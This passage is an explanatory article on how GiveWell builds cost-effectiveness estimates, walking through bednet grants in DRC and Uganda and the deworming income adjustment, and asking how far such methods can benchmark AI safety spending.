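# GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analysis as a benchmark for models of AI safety spending

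## What does it mean to use GiveWell as a benchmark for AI safety?

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies how much good charitable programs do per dollar, publishes its research for free and directs donations to those it finds most cost-effective. It began with a group of friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where their own donations would do the most good, but couldn't find out from guides for donors or from charities. According to GiveWell, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to work on the question full time. Most of the money GiveWell directs pays for health programs in poor countries, such as mosquito nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and vaccination.

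GiveWell also comes up often as a benchmark in arguments about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some people state the value of a research grant, or of a whole career, as an equivalent donation to GiveWell. Others treat GiveWell's methods as the standard, and ask why nobody evaluates AI safety organizations as carefully and publicly.

In the twelve months to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Of the money directed, 39% went to malaria programs, 12% to vaccination, 9% to treatment of malnutrition and 3% to programs that mainly raise incomes. GiveWell expects the year's grants to save about 86,000 lives, counting only grants with reducing deaths as a primary aim. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*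 (2026) reports that the organization's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years and that its 2026 grants would probably approach or exceed $1 billion.

Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until recently and also funds AI safety work. On November 30, 2026, it promised another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, bringing its commitments for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, called those recommendations "the gold standard" for evidence-based global health giving.

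### Problem, effect, cost

GiveWell usually does a cost-effectiveness analysis for each grant, estimating the good done per dollar. The basic calculation multiplies the size of the problem among the people a program will reach by the share of that problem the program removes, then divides by the cost. For vitamin A supplements, as Isabel Arjmand explained in an introduction to GiveWell's methods, the researchers start with how many children in the program would otherwise have died, then estimate how much the supplements reduce that number.

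An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a district has 100,000 young children, and malaria kills 500 of them a year. A program to hand out nets would cost $1 million and cut those deaths by 40% for one year.

- Size of the problem: 500 deaths
- Effect: 40% of 500, or 200 deaths averted
- Cost: $1,000,000 ÷ 200, or $5,000 per death averted

The answer is realistic even though the inputs are made up. For the four programs it calls its Top Charities, GiveWell (2021) now gives an average cost per life saved of between $3,500 and $5,500, based on grants from 2022 through 2024. This is far more than the roughly $6 it costs to deliver a net because most children who get a net would have survived without one, so it takes many nets to prevent one death. The real models are much longer than three lines. Arjmand mentions dozens of parameters and assumptions, including whether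 a study's result will hold in a new place and whether another funder would have paid for the program anyway.

Cost per death averted can't be used to compare a program that saves lives with one that raises incomes. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) estimates very roughly that $10,000 might double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. To choose among these, GiveWell measures every benefit in "units of value", where one unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. It puts averting a newborn's death at 84 units and a five-year-old's at 134 (GiveWell, 2025).

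If we use a round figure of 120 units for each child's death averted in the toy district, the 200 deaths averted are worth 24,000 units, and the $1 million program achieves 0.024 units per dollar. GiveWell compares results like this with a fixed benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar, its estimate of the value of simply raising a poor person's consumption by a dollar. The toy program does eight times as well, so GiveWell would describe it as "8x". Since May 2026, a program has usually needed 6x to get funding.

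Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* defines a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) as the loss of one year in perfect health. The loss can come from illness or early death. Health economists often rank programs by dollars per DALY averted, so a lower figure is better. GiveWell draws on related health measures but does not rely on DALYs alone, partly because many of its programs also affect income.

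The other term is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from a stated range. In the toy district, yearly deaths might range from 400 to 600 and the effect from 20% to 60%. The single answer of 8x then becomes a spread from about 3x to about 14x. Few runs land near either end, because that takes an extreme draw on both inputs at once. The spread is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs, which matters a lot for AI.

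### Counting a lower chance of catastrophe

In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025), Lydia Nottingham divided most AI safety work into "guarding" and "robustness". Guarding means building checks so that companies develop or release AI models only when it is safe. It includes technical testing, outside audits and campaigns for safety standards or for a pause in development. Robustness work tries to make the systems themselves safer. One example is alignment research, which aims to give an AI system the goals its makers intended. Nottingham put other useful support under "facilitating".

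These projects mainly aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and few of them save an identifiable person this year. The three-part calculation still applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, which is 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Suppose also that a $100 million program removes one thousandth of that risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.999%.

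- Size of the problem: 80 million expected deaths
- Effect: one thousandth of that, or 80,000 expected deaths averted
- Cost: $100,000,000 ÷ 80,000, or $1,250 per expected death averted

On paper, this is four times as cost-effective as the nets. The arithmetic is fine, but only the effect of the nets can be tested in a trial. Malaria deaths happen every year, so researchers can estimate how many there are and compare villages with nets to villages without. If the true effect of nets were 20% rather than 40%, a good enough trial could show it. Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe falling from 1% to 0.999%, and there is no second world to use as a comparison group. If no catastrophe comes, the program may have worked, it may have done nothing, or there may never have been a danger.

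So the effect has to be estimated by judgment, and the cost per expected death averted is inversely proportional to it. If the program were ten times weaker, the cost would rise to $12,500, well above that of the nets, and if it were ten times stronger, the cost would fall to $125. The effect could even be negative. Nottingham lists "high downside risks" among the obvious obstacles to this sort of analysis, and a project can backfire if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems more than it makes them safe. The size of the problem is also disputable, since the total changes enormously if it includes people who would otherwise be born in later centuries.

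### Yardstick and standard

Using GiveWell as a yardstick requires only one figure from it, the cost of saving a life. If the hypothetical AI program is expected to avert 80,000 deaths, then at $5,000 per life, it would take a $400 million donation to GiveWell's top programs to save as many people. The AI program costs $100 million, so each dollar spent on it does as much good as $4 given to GiveWell.

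Coefficient Giving makes this kind of conversion when it compares its own funding threshold in global health with GiveWell's. A threshold of 1,000x in its units is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's. The comparison is useful because if one funder's threshold were higher, shifting money toward that funder would do more good at no extra cost. But those two scales measure much the same things, mainly health and income. Comparing bed nets with a lower chance of extinction requires an exchange rate between benefits that are much less alike.

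The other use of GiveWell is as a standard of evidence and transparency. An evaluator who meets this standard uses trials, surveys and actual costs wherever they exist, states where they relied on judgment instead, and publishes the whole calculation so that others can change the inputs or find mistakes.

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted in September 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, Michaël Trazzi asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given organization would reduce the risk of extinction, ideally compared with GiveWell's best charities. The leading answer was that no AI safety GiveWell exists. The commenter thought nobody could produce such estimates with anything close to GiveWell's rigor. Extremely rough estimates were possible, but people would have to invent key inputs, readers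 would disagree about them, and different choices would radically change the result. The commenter still wanted people to make more of these estimates, as a way of putting their beliefs into numbers.

Another commenter saw some promise in stating a worldview and then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if it were true. GiveWell does something similar on a smaller scale, with a public tool that lets donors enter their own values.

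A model can state its results in GiveWell's units without meeting GiveWell's standard of evidence. The invented program above comes out at $400 million in GiveWell donations whether its one-thousandth came from a careful study or from a guess. Commenters on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another post on the forum, disagreed over this point. One claimed that if GiveWell only wanted to save as many lives as possible, it would probably recommend only AI safety organizations. Another replied that this misread GiveWell, and pointed to Karnofsky's 2011 argument against taking such estimates at face value. On that view, whether an estimate is worth acting on depends partly on how strong the evidence behind it is.

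### How far GiveWell trusts its own numbers

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. It uses them to spot large differences between programs and to make its staff think through the relevant questions. GiveWell uses the analysis mainly to test whether a program clears its funding threshold, and does not design it to rank the programs above that threshold. When two estimates are close, GiveWell decides based on other factors, such as an organization's track record. It rounds its cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because it does not think its models are precise enough to show smaller differences.

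For AI safety, the roughness of GiveWell's estimates matters less than uncertainty about a program's effect. If GiveWell's cost per life saved were off by a factor of two, a dollar spent on the hypothetical AI program would be worth $2 or $8 of GiveWell donations instead of $4. If the guess about the program's effect were off by a factor of ten, that dollar would be worth 40 cents or $40.

GiveWell's caution comes partly from an error it found in someone else's work. In its early years, it relied largely on estimates from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report on global health from a project that included the World Bank and the World Health Organization (GiveWell 2017). The report estimated that treating common intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, which made deworming look like one of the most cost-effective programs in global health. In 2011 GiveWell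 examined that figure and found it was wrong by a factor of about 100.

GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how GiveWell found the mistakes. The figure did not fit what GiveWell knew about the treatment, and another study had arrived at $280. After months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell obtained the original spreadsheet. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment due to one kind of worm, and the spreadsheet overstated both how common and how severe it was. It counted every child at risk as having the symptom, although only about 5% of them did. It also applied a rate per million children to a group of about 209,000. The severity score came from a published table with two entries switched, so the impairment scored 0.463, almost as bad as blindness, instead of 0.024. Correcting these and two other errors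 raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY.

GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, and its own best estimate at the time was $30 to $80. It also admitted that its first message to the spreadsheet's author had missed one of the five errors and contained substantial mistakes of its own. It has since done its own analysis for any grant it considers, and it publishes the details of the grants it recommends.

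Anyone who models an AI safety grant can publish the spreadsheet, which lets readers catch a misplaced decimal or a wrong denominator. It is harder to check the inputs against outside facts, as GiveWell could. The inputs in the spreadsheet GiveWell checked implied that this one symptom caused the loss of 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren, while the official estimate for all of the worm's symptoms in the same group was 31,000. No comparable count exists for catastrophes that AI safety work has prevented, so an estimate of its effect could be 100 times too high even if every formula in the spreadsheet were correct.

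## How does GiveWell get from bednet trials to a value per dollar?

The mesh of an insecticide-treated bednet keeps mosquitoes away from the sleeper, and the insecticide repels or kills them. Researchers started testing these nets in randomized trials in the 1980s. They gave treated nets to randomly chosen villages or households and compared malaria cases or child deaths there with those in villages or households without them.

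GiveWell relies on a 2018 review of these trials by Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. According to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), the review covers 23 trials run between 1985 and 2002, most in the 1990s. The trials that counted child deaths included large ones in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell uses the 12 trials that compared treated nets with no nets, rather than the 11 that compared them with untreated nets, because a family that misses out on a distribution today probably has no net.

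In the five trials that measured deaths, handing out treated nets cut deaths from all causes among children under five by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). In the five that measured illness, it cut malaria cases by 45% (36% to 52%). Only one trial contributed to both results. The smaller effect on deaths is expected, since nets do little about the many other causes of death in young children.

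GiveWell starts from the 45% fall in malaria cases, even though the 17% fall in child deaths is a direct measurement of lives saved. Malaria causes a much larger share of child deaths in some places than in others, so applying the 17% to every country would assume the same mix of causes of death as in the 1990s trials. Starting from cases lets GiveWell use a local malaria death rate, but it then has to assume that malaria deaths fall by the same proportion as cases. This assumption has some support from two trials in which severe malaria fell by 44%, almost the same as ordinary malaria, although the interval was wide (18% to 62%).

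Much of GiveWell's model corrects for differences between the trials and today's campaigns. Most of the nets in the trials needed new insecticide about every six months, and in some trials staff visited homes to check that people were using them. No trial measured results beyond two years, while most countries now hand out nets about every three years. Mosquitoes have also become harder to kill since the trials.

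### Bringing the trial result up to date

GiveWell published every step of the correction for Uganda:

- Fall in malaria cases where researchers handed out nets: 45%
- Fall among children who actually slept under them: 45% ÷ 70%, or 64%
- After an 11% loss to insecticide resistance: 57%
- After two further cuts of 5% each: about 51%

GiveWell divides by 70% because the 45% is an average over everyone who was offered a net, including people who never used it. Three of the five trials reported how many people slept under their nets, and the average was 72%, which GiveWell rounds down. If users got all the benefit, their cases must have fallen by 64%. That assumption isn't quite right, because killing mosquitoes also protects neighbors without nets. The error has little effect on the estimate as long as people use nets about as much as they did in the trials, since GiveWell later multiplies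 by current use.

GiveWell estimates that insecticide resistance makes the nets meant for Uganda 11% less effective than those in the trials. It attributes 73% of the protection in the trials to insecticide and the other 27% to the physical barrier. In tests on wild mosquitoes, insecticide is now only 38% as deadly in Uganda as it was in the trials, so an ordinary net would keep 0.38 × 73% + 27%, or about 55%, of its old effect. But the nets meant for Uganda also contain PBO, a chemical that makes resistant mosquitoes vulnerable again. GiveWell thinks PBO works in 82% of the country, where the loss is only 4%. Averaging that with a 45% loss everywhere else gives the 11% figure. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* acknowledges that differences between countries in the resistance data are probably mostly noise.

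GiveWell staff chose round numbers for the two 5% cuts. One adjusts for internal validity, the chance that the trials overstated the effect on the people they studied. GiveWell has no specific concern about these trials, but it expects published studies in general to overstate effects. The other adjusts for external validity, and covers any differences between the trials and current campaigns that GiveWell has not accounted for elsewhere.

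GiveWell has recently tried to check the effect of nets against real campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Provinces there distribute nets at different times, so a 2023–24 national household survey made it possible to compare children born just before and just after a campaign. *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that in rural, high-malaria areas, mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among children born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model implies a fall of at most about 14% in those areas.

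The match is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so the true effect on deaths could be zero. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gave a clearer result (p = 0.021). In a heading in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell says that nets "significantly reduce child deaths in DRC", which is more confident than that interval allows. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

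### One grant from start to finish

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for a net campaign in Ituri, a province of DRC. The money went to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets for national campaigns. It was for delivering 4.4 million nets that an earlier GiveWell grant had paid for. GiveWell's model uses the full cost of buying and delivering a net, even if a grant covers only one of these.

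The table shows the calculation GiveWell published in July 2026. "Outside model" means another organization estimated the number with a statistical model. Several inputs come from budgets and household surveys, which are measurements of a sort but not trials. The multiples after 9x are calculated from GiveWell's rounded percentages.

| Input | Value | Main basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
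| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | Budgets and surveys, adjusted by staff | 400,000 children |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | Surveys and staff judgment | 300,000 extra children under nets |
| Years of effective protection | 1.5 | Field studies of wear, adjusted by staff | 450,000 child-years |
| Yearly malaria death rate without nets | 1.1% | Outside models, adjusted by staff | 5,000 deaths expected |
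| Reduction in those deaths | 50% | Trials, adjusted by staff | 2,500 deaths averted, at $3,800 each |
| Value of each death averted | 116 units | Moral weight | 9x |
| Deaths averted at age five and over | 17% of benefits | Outside model and staff judgment | 11x |
| Higher income in later life | 21% of benefits | Historical studies, cut heavily by staff | 14x |
| Other benefits and harms | +53% | Mostly staff judgment | 22x |
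| Delivery and monitoring problems | −25% | Staff judgment | 17x |
| Effect on other funders | −5% | Staff judgment | 16x |

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which describes the December 2024 grant that bought the nets, assigns 116 units of value to each death averted, so averting 2,500 deaths is worth 290,000 units. Dividing by $9.6 million gives 0.030 units per dollar. Dividing that by GiveWell's benchmark gives 9x rather than 10x, because the benchmark is closer to 0.0033 than 0.003 before rounding.

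### Children reached and years of protection

A net costs a few dollars to deliver, but protecting one child costs $24 because some nets go unused and most of the people who sleep under the others are not young children. For Uganda, GiveWell put the cost of a delivered net at $4.25, not counting government staff time. It assumed that people use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one in use, and that 17% of those people are under five. Dividing $4.25 by all three numbers gives about $22 per child protected.

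Readers can't check the whole calculation because AMF and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the world's largest malaria funder, did not let GiveWell publish their detailed costs. AMF worried that manufacturers would use the prices against it in negotiations. The assumption about net use is rough. GiveWell starts from use in the trials and takes off 10% because it expects people to use nets less when nobody visits to remind them.

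The published arithmetic helps readers catch mistakes. A simplified GiveWell table for Uganda lists 65,838 children reached for $1 million at $22 each, but $1 million divided by $22 is about 45,000. GiveWell's fuller report from the same month has the correct number, and lists the program at 15.5x instead of the simplified table's 18x.

Surveys found that fewer people slept under nets in Ituri than in most other provinces. The latest survey, though, seems to have reached Ituri just before or during a net campaign, when many old nets would have worn out. An earlier one covered a much larger province that the government has since split up. AMF's own surveys found only a small gap. For Ituri, GiveWell reduced its national estimate of net use by 15%, to 62%.

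Some of the children reached would have slept under a net even without the campaign, perhaps one they got from a clinic. In the trials, 5% to 10% of people in the comparison groups had nets. GiveWell used to assume that the same share applied today, though it suspected that 20% was more realistic. It now enters this share as a separate input, which is 24% for Ituri.

The 1.5 years of protection are years in which a net works as well as the nets in the trials did. In 2023 GiveWell used 11 field studies of one common brand to estimate that its nets gave 98% of trial-level protection in the first year, 77% in the second and 52% in the third. These add up to 2.27 years, which GiveWell reduced to 2.0 for Uganda to account for cheaper brands and for old nets that families throw away. None of the trials that measured deaths had recorded how badly their nets tore, so GiveWell guessed that those nets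 suffered a third less damage than modern ones.

Nets wear out faster in DRC. GiveWell found from the 2023–24 survey that more than 80% of babies under one sleep under a net just after a campaign there, but only about half do two years later, and about 20% after three years. This is partly why GiveWell is now paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

### The malaria death rate

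The death rate matters more than any other input in the table. GiveWell thinks the true rate in Ituri could easily be as low as 0.44% or as high as 1.8%, which would change the final result to 6x or 25x.

The countries where GiveWell funds nets have no reliable count of malaria deaths, because many people die without a doctor present and malaria is hard to tell from other fevers afterward. So GiveWell took its 2023 death rates from the Global Burden of Disease, a project at the University of Washington that estimates deaths by cause for every country. As GiveWell notes, these estimates come from statistical models. One model predicts how common malaria infection is in every five-kilometer square of sub-Saharan Africa.

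GiveWell then makes two large upward adjustments to the malaria death rate. In Uganda, 0.24% of young children died of malaria each year, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. GiveWell assumed that for each of these deaths, another 0.75 were recorded under another cause, such as malnutrition, but would not have happened without malaria. That raised the rate to 0.41%. Most children in Uganda already slept under nets, so the rate for a child without one had to be higher. If 70% of children have nets that cut their risk by 51%, the rate for the rest is 0.41% ÷ (1 − 0.70 × 0.51), or 0.64%.

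The 0.75 is a compromise between conflicting sources. The net trials implied a ratio of up to 1.5, since deaths from all causes fell by more than malaria alone could explain. Malaria experts told GiveWell that 0.5 to 1 was the accepted range. Studies of water treatment, which also prevents infections, suggested 2.7. GiveWell calls its choice "a highly uncertain best guess", and has since lowered the ratio for DRC to about 0.57.

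GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), on a $276 million grant for nets across the DRC, begins with deaths from all causes. GiveWell averages three estimates of the share of children who die before age five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) to get 8.4%. It attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria, and 56% when it includes indirect deaths. GiveWell thinks the 56% could be off by 30% in either direction.

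One outside check comes from Sierra Leone, where researchers took tissue samples from 294 young children who had died and found that malaria had played a part in 43% of the deaths. GiveWell considers this broadly similar to its 56% estimate for DRC. But GiveWell also estimates 56% for Sierra Leone, the only country where a direct comparison is possible, and the study's figure is about a quarter lower. The study is the closest thing to a direct measurement of this input, but it covered a single set of sites and may not represent the whole country.

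### Older people, incomes and other effects

Nets also protect older children and adults, who die of malaria less often. In the Uganda model, GiveWell used the Global Burden of Disease's ratio of malaria deaths in this older group to deaths in younger children (0.3 to 1). It assumed that nets work 80% as well for the older group, partly because they go to bed later, when mosquitoes are already biting. GiveWell had found no published estimate to base the 80% on.

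GiveWell's estimate of income gains requires a longer chain of reasoning. GiveWell knows of no trial that followed children protected from malaria into their working lives, so it relies on two studies of campaigns that nearly eliminated the disease decades ago, mainly by spraying DDT. Hoyt Bleakley studied the American South in the 1920s and three Latin American countries, comparing people born before and after the campaigns in areas with a lot of malaria and areas with little. In the South, incomes grew about 16% more in the worst-affected areas. David Cutler and colleagues used a similar method for India in the 1950s and found that household spending rose by around 4% for men and not at all for women.

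GiveWell converts both results into a gain per childhood case of malaria averted, and they come out close together, at 2.2% and 2% of adult income. It then cuts the average of 2.15% to 0.6%:

- Multiply by 40%, because the studies are old and not randomized
- Multiply by 75%, because neither study found gains for women
- Multiply by 90%, because nets prevent fewer lingering infections than elimination did

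The small gain of 0.6% adds up because young children in Uganda without nets get malaria about once a year on average, and GiveWell counts the gain over 40 years of work. In the Uganda model, higher income made up 32% of the benefits. GiveWell said it was "nervous" about depending so much on speculative evidence. In Ituri, where malaria kills more children, income's share is 21%.

GiveWell then adjusts for a group of smaller effects, which add a net 53% for Ituri. The adjustment for Uganda was +38%, and the largest part GiveWell listed was 20% for the money and time that families and clinics save when fewer children get sick. GiveWell uses the same 20% for all its top child health programs. Nonfatal illness, anemia and stillbirths added 9% each. GiveWell subtracted 4% because children who catch malaria less often may build up less immunity, and 15% because extra money may go to areas with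 less malaria. It describes all of these figures as rough best guesses.

The 25% cut for delivery and monitoring is unusually large, compared with 4% in Uganda. Ituri is unsafe, so fewer people can check on a distribution, and GiveWell thinks more nets may go missing unnoticed. GiveWell had been taking off 10% for biased monitoring in DRC and raised this to 15% for Ituri.

### Whether someone else would have paid

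GiveWell uses "funging", from "fungible", to mean that a donation replaces money another funder would have given. The donor can't take full credit for the nets, because the donation effectively pays for whatever the other funder does with the money it saves.

For Uganda, GiveWell guessed that there was a 40% chance that the Global Fund or the President's Malaria Initiative, a US government program, would have bought the nets if AMF had not. It estimated that their next choice of project would do about a fifth as much good. If they would have bought the nets, 80% of the benefit is therefore lost, so the expected loss is 40% × 80%, or 32%. Uganda seemed to fall between Nigeria (20%), which GiveWell considered short of malaria funding, and Togo (60%), where the Global Fund's budget had grown quickly.

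In Ituri the chance is only 5%, so the discount is 4%. The United States, the Global Fund's largest donor, cut foreign aid in 2025, and the Global Fund then cut its malaria budget for DRC by 12%. GiveWell concluded that nobody else was likely to pay for the nets. The aid cuts left children without nets and also raised GiveWell's estimate of its grant's cost-effectiveness.

These probabilities are guesses about what other organizations would have done, and GiveWell can rarely check them. It does know that funging happens, because it has seen national malaria programs reduce their requests to the Global Fund by the number of nets they expected from AMF.

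Larger grants make this problem worse. The $276 million grant will buy 92 million nets for the DRC, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional. GiveWell expects that the Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, money it can now spend on delivering AMF's nets. GiveWell will be paying for about two-thirds of the country's net campaigns, and it worries that other funders may scale back in later years.

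### The cost of averting a death

GiveWell puts the final cost in Ituri at $3,700 per life saved. This is slightly lower than the $3,800 in the table, which covers only young children and comes before any discounts. The share of benefits that goes to older people implies roughly 1,100 more deaths averted, which would lower the cost to about $2,700. The discounts for delivery, monitoring and other funders raise it to about $3,700. The +53% hardly changes the cost per life saved, since most of it is for benefits other than preventing deaths.

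Other recent grants cost somewhat more per life saved. In December 2024, GiveWell estimated about $4,300 per life saved for Nigeria. It expects the $276 million grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell puts the average for bednet grants from 2022 through 2024 at $5,500.

Most of this variation comes from differences between places rather than between nets. The December 2024 grant covered four countries, and GiveWell estimated that malaria death rates ranged from 0.26% a year in Zambia to 1.11% in Ituri. Its cost-effectiveness estimates varied from 9x to 19x across locations.

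### How much the trials contribute

GiveWell multiplies the inputs, so the trials don't account for a fixed share of the 16x. If nets did not prevent malaria, the whole figure would be zero, including the income gains and the savings on treatment. But the trials estimate the reduction in malaria cases fairly precisely. Replacing the 45% estimate with the low or high end of its 95% interval (36% or 52%) would change the result from 16x to about 13x or 18x. The death rate, which comes from outside models and staff adjustments, could change it much more.

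The last three adjustments in the table (+53%, −25% and −5%) nearly cancel out, raising the result by about 9%, from 14x to 16x. In Uganda, the same three steps lowered the result by about 10%. The small net effect is partly luck, since staff set each adjustment separately and some are large.

A stricter version of the Ituri estimate would count only the deaths of young children, the benefit closest to what the trials measured, and keep the discounts for delivery, monitoring and other funders. It comes to 9 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 6.4x, just above GiveWell's 6x funding threshold. The other nine or ten multiples in the full estimate come from older people's lives, later income and the bundle of smaller effects, where the evidence is weaker. The strict estimate still depends on the modeled death rate, and would fall to about 5x if that rate were too high by as much as the Sierra Leone samples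 suggest.

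## How does GiveWell use a large effect found in one deworming study?

Intestinal worms infect about one in five people worldwide and can leave children anemic, weak and stunted, as Hamory, Miguel and colleagues note in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (2021). The pills that kill the worms are safe, and programs usually treat every child in a school because testing each child would cost far more than the treatment. Evidence Action, a nonprofit whose Deworm the World program helps governments run these campaigns, puts the average cost at less than 50 cents per treatment.

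Worms rarely kill, so deworming saves far fewer lives than bednets. Almost all its value in GiveWell's model comes from the chance that children treated now will earn more as adults, and the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment in Kenya. Deworming is the GiveWell program most similar to AI safety work, because it costs little and its benefit is uncertain but could be large and lasting.

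### The Kenyan school trial

In 1998 a nonprofit began handing out deworming pills in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. It could not afford to start in all 75 schools at once, so it divided them into three groups of 25, putting every third school on a list sorted by area and enrollment into the same group. The groups started in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Economists could then compare the 50 early schools with the 25 late ones, whose pupils got 2.4 fewer years of treatment on average.

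At the start, more than 90% of children in Busia had worms, and over a third had moderate or heavy infections. In 2004 two of the economists, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, reported that absences in the treated schools had fallen by a quarter over the first two years. They also found fewer infections among untreated children in the same schools and in others up to 4 kilometers away. The Center for Global Development considers this plausible, because worms spread through feces and treated children pass on fewer.

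Researchers followed about 7,500 of the pupils into adulthood and surveyed them roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. They tracked down people who had moved across Kenya and beyond, and in the last round they reached 84% of those still alive. Hamory and colleagues pooled the surveys and compared people from the early schools with people from the late ones:

| Group | Difference in consumption | Difference in earnings |
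|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +14% | +7% |
| Men | +20% | +7% |
| Women | +5% | +6% |
| Over 12 at the start | +46% | +22% |
| 12 or younger at the start | −8% | −6% |

Neither result for the full sample is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If deworming had no effect, chance would produce a consumption gap this large about 6% of the time and an earnings gap this large about 30% of the time.

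The researchers had predicted that age would matter little by the 20-year survey, but all the measured gain came from people who were over 12 when the program began. Hamory and colleagues offer some possible reasons. Deworming added almost half a year of schooling for the older pupils and almost none for the younger ones. Schooling can't be the whole explanation, though, because women gained more schooling than men and still saw less economic benefit. Many older pupils in the late schools also left before they received any pills, which would sharpen the contrast with the early schools.

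Even a modest income gain would be worth far more than the pills cost. Hamory and colleagues estimate that deworming returns 37% a year on the money spent, even if the gains stop 25 years after treatment.

### What other trials found

Most trials have found little sign that deworming makes children healthier or better at school, as it presumably should if it raises their adult incomes by a tenth. Cochrane's *Deworming school children in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2019 review of 51 trials, concluded that regular treatment of all children probably does not improve height, hemoglobin, cognition or school performance. Attendance was 2% higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 8% higher. Two older studies found large weight gains, while trials published since 2000 found an average gain of only 0.02 kg.

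Croke, Hamory and colleagues, including Miguel and Kremer, reached a more favorable conclusion in *Meta-analysis and public policy* (2024). They argued that earlier reviews had too little statistical power, so they added five studies and took different estimates from another eight, using the most precise methods available. In places where more than 20% of children had worms, they found that mass treatment added 0.15 kg of weight (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24) and 0.09 cm of height. The effect on hemoglobin was not significant.

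They also found Cochrane's position puzzling. Both sides agree that deworming helps children known to have worms, so treating every child in a place where many have them should produce a smaller average benefit, but not zero.

The two sides' estimates of weight gain are close, despite their dispute. According to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Cochrane's 2019 data imply a gain of 0.11 kg, while an earlier version of the rival analysis found 0.13 kg. The main difference is that Cochrane's confidence interval just includes zero.

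Supporters of mass treatment also cite other long-term research. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* describes a trial in Uganda in which children with more years of deworming had better reading and math scores seven to eight years later. In the Kenyan trial area, children who were infants during the program, and so got no pills, did better on cognitive tests ten years later. Both findings make a lasting effect more believable, but neither concerns income.

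In 2015, two reanalyses of the original Kenyan data started a public argument that became known as the "worm wars". GiveWell read both reanalyses and an updated Cochrane review, and wrote in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* that they did not change its overall assessment.

### Keeping 13% of the income gain

GiveWell averages the consumption and earnings results from the three adult surveys and gets a gain of 0.109 in the natural logarithm of income, or about 11%, which it often rounds to 10%. It then estimates that 13% of the gain would appear again if someone could run a perfect version of the experiment under the same conditions. This reduces 0.109 to about 0.014, or a 1.4% rise in income.

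GiveWell says it makes such a large cut because nobody has replicated the income result elsewhere and because the gain seems implausibly large compared with the small effects on things like years of schooling. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen describes the cut as a compromise between the trial and GiveWell's prior, which is what it would have expected without the trial's income results. The prior was a gain of about 1%, and the trial raised the estimate to 1.4%.

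A certain gain of 1.4% has about the same expected value as a 13% chance that the full gain is real and an 87% chance that there is no gain. This is why people describe deworming as a bet, although GiveWell did not derive the number this way.

Much of the reasoning appears in *Deworming replicability adjustment*, a 2018 working paper by a GiveWell researcher. It considers three ways in which deworming could raise income and estimates how much of the reported gain to keep if each were the real explanation:

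- Weight: 4%
- Cognition: 14%
- Schooling: 16%

Weight gain can explain very little of the effect on income. The working paper cites a model in which an extra 0.1 kg raises adult income by 0.1%. At that rate, even the gain that Croke and colleagues found would raise income by only about 0.15%. The long argument over weight therefore matters much less to GiveWell's estimate than one might expect.

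The evidence on cognition leaves room for a larger effect mainly because it is imprecise. The trial most like the Kenyan one tested only 246 children in Guatemala. It found almost no effect on intelligence, but its results were consistent with a gain of nearly five IQ points, which the researcher took to be worth about 5% of income. A bigger trial with the same average result would have led to a figure below 14%. Cochrane later pooled eight trials of cognition with more than 35,000 participants and still found little or no effect. This counts against the 14%, at least if those children had as many worms as the children in Busia.

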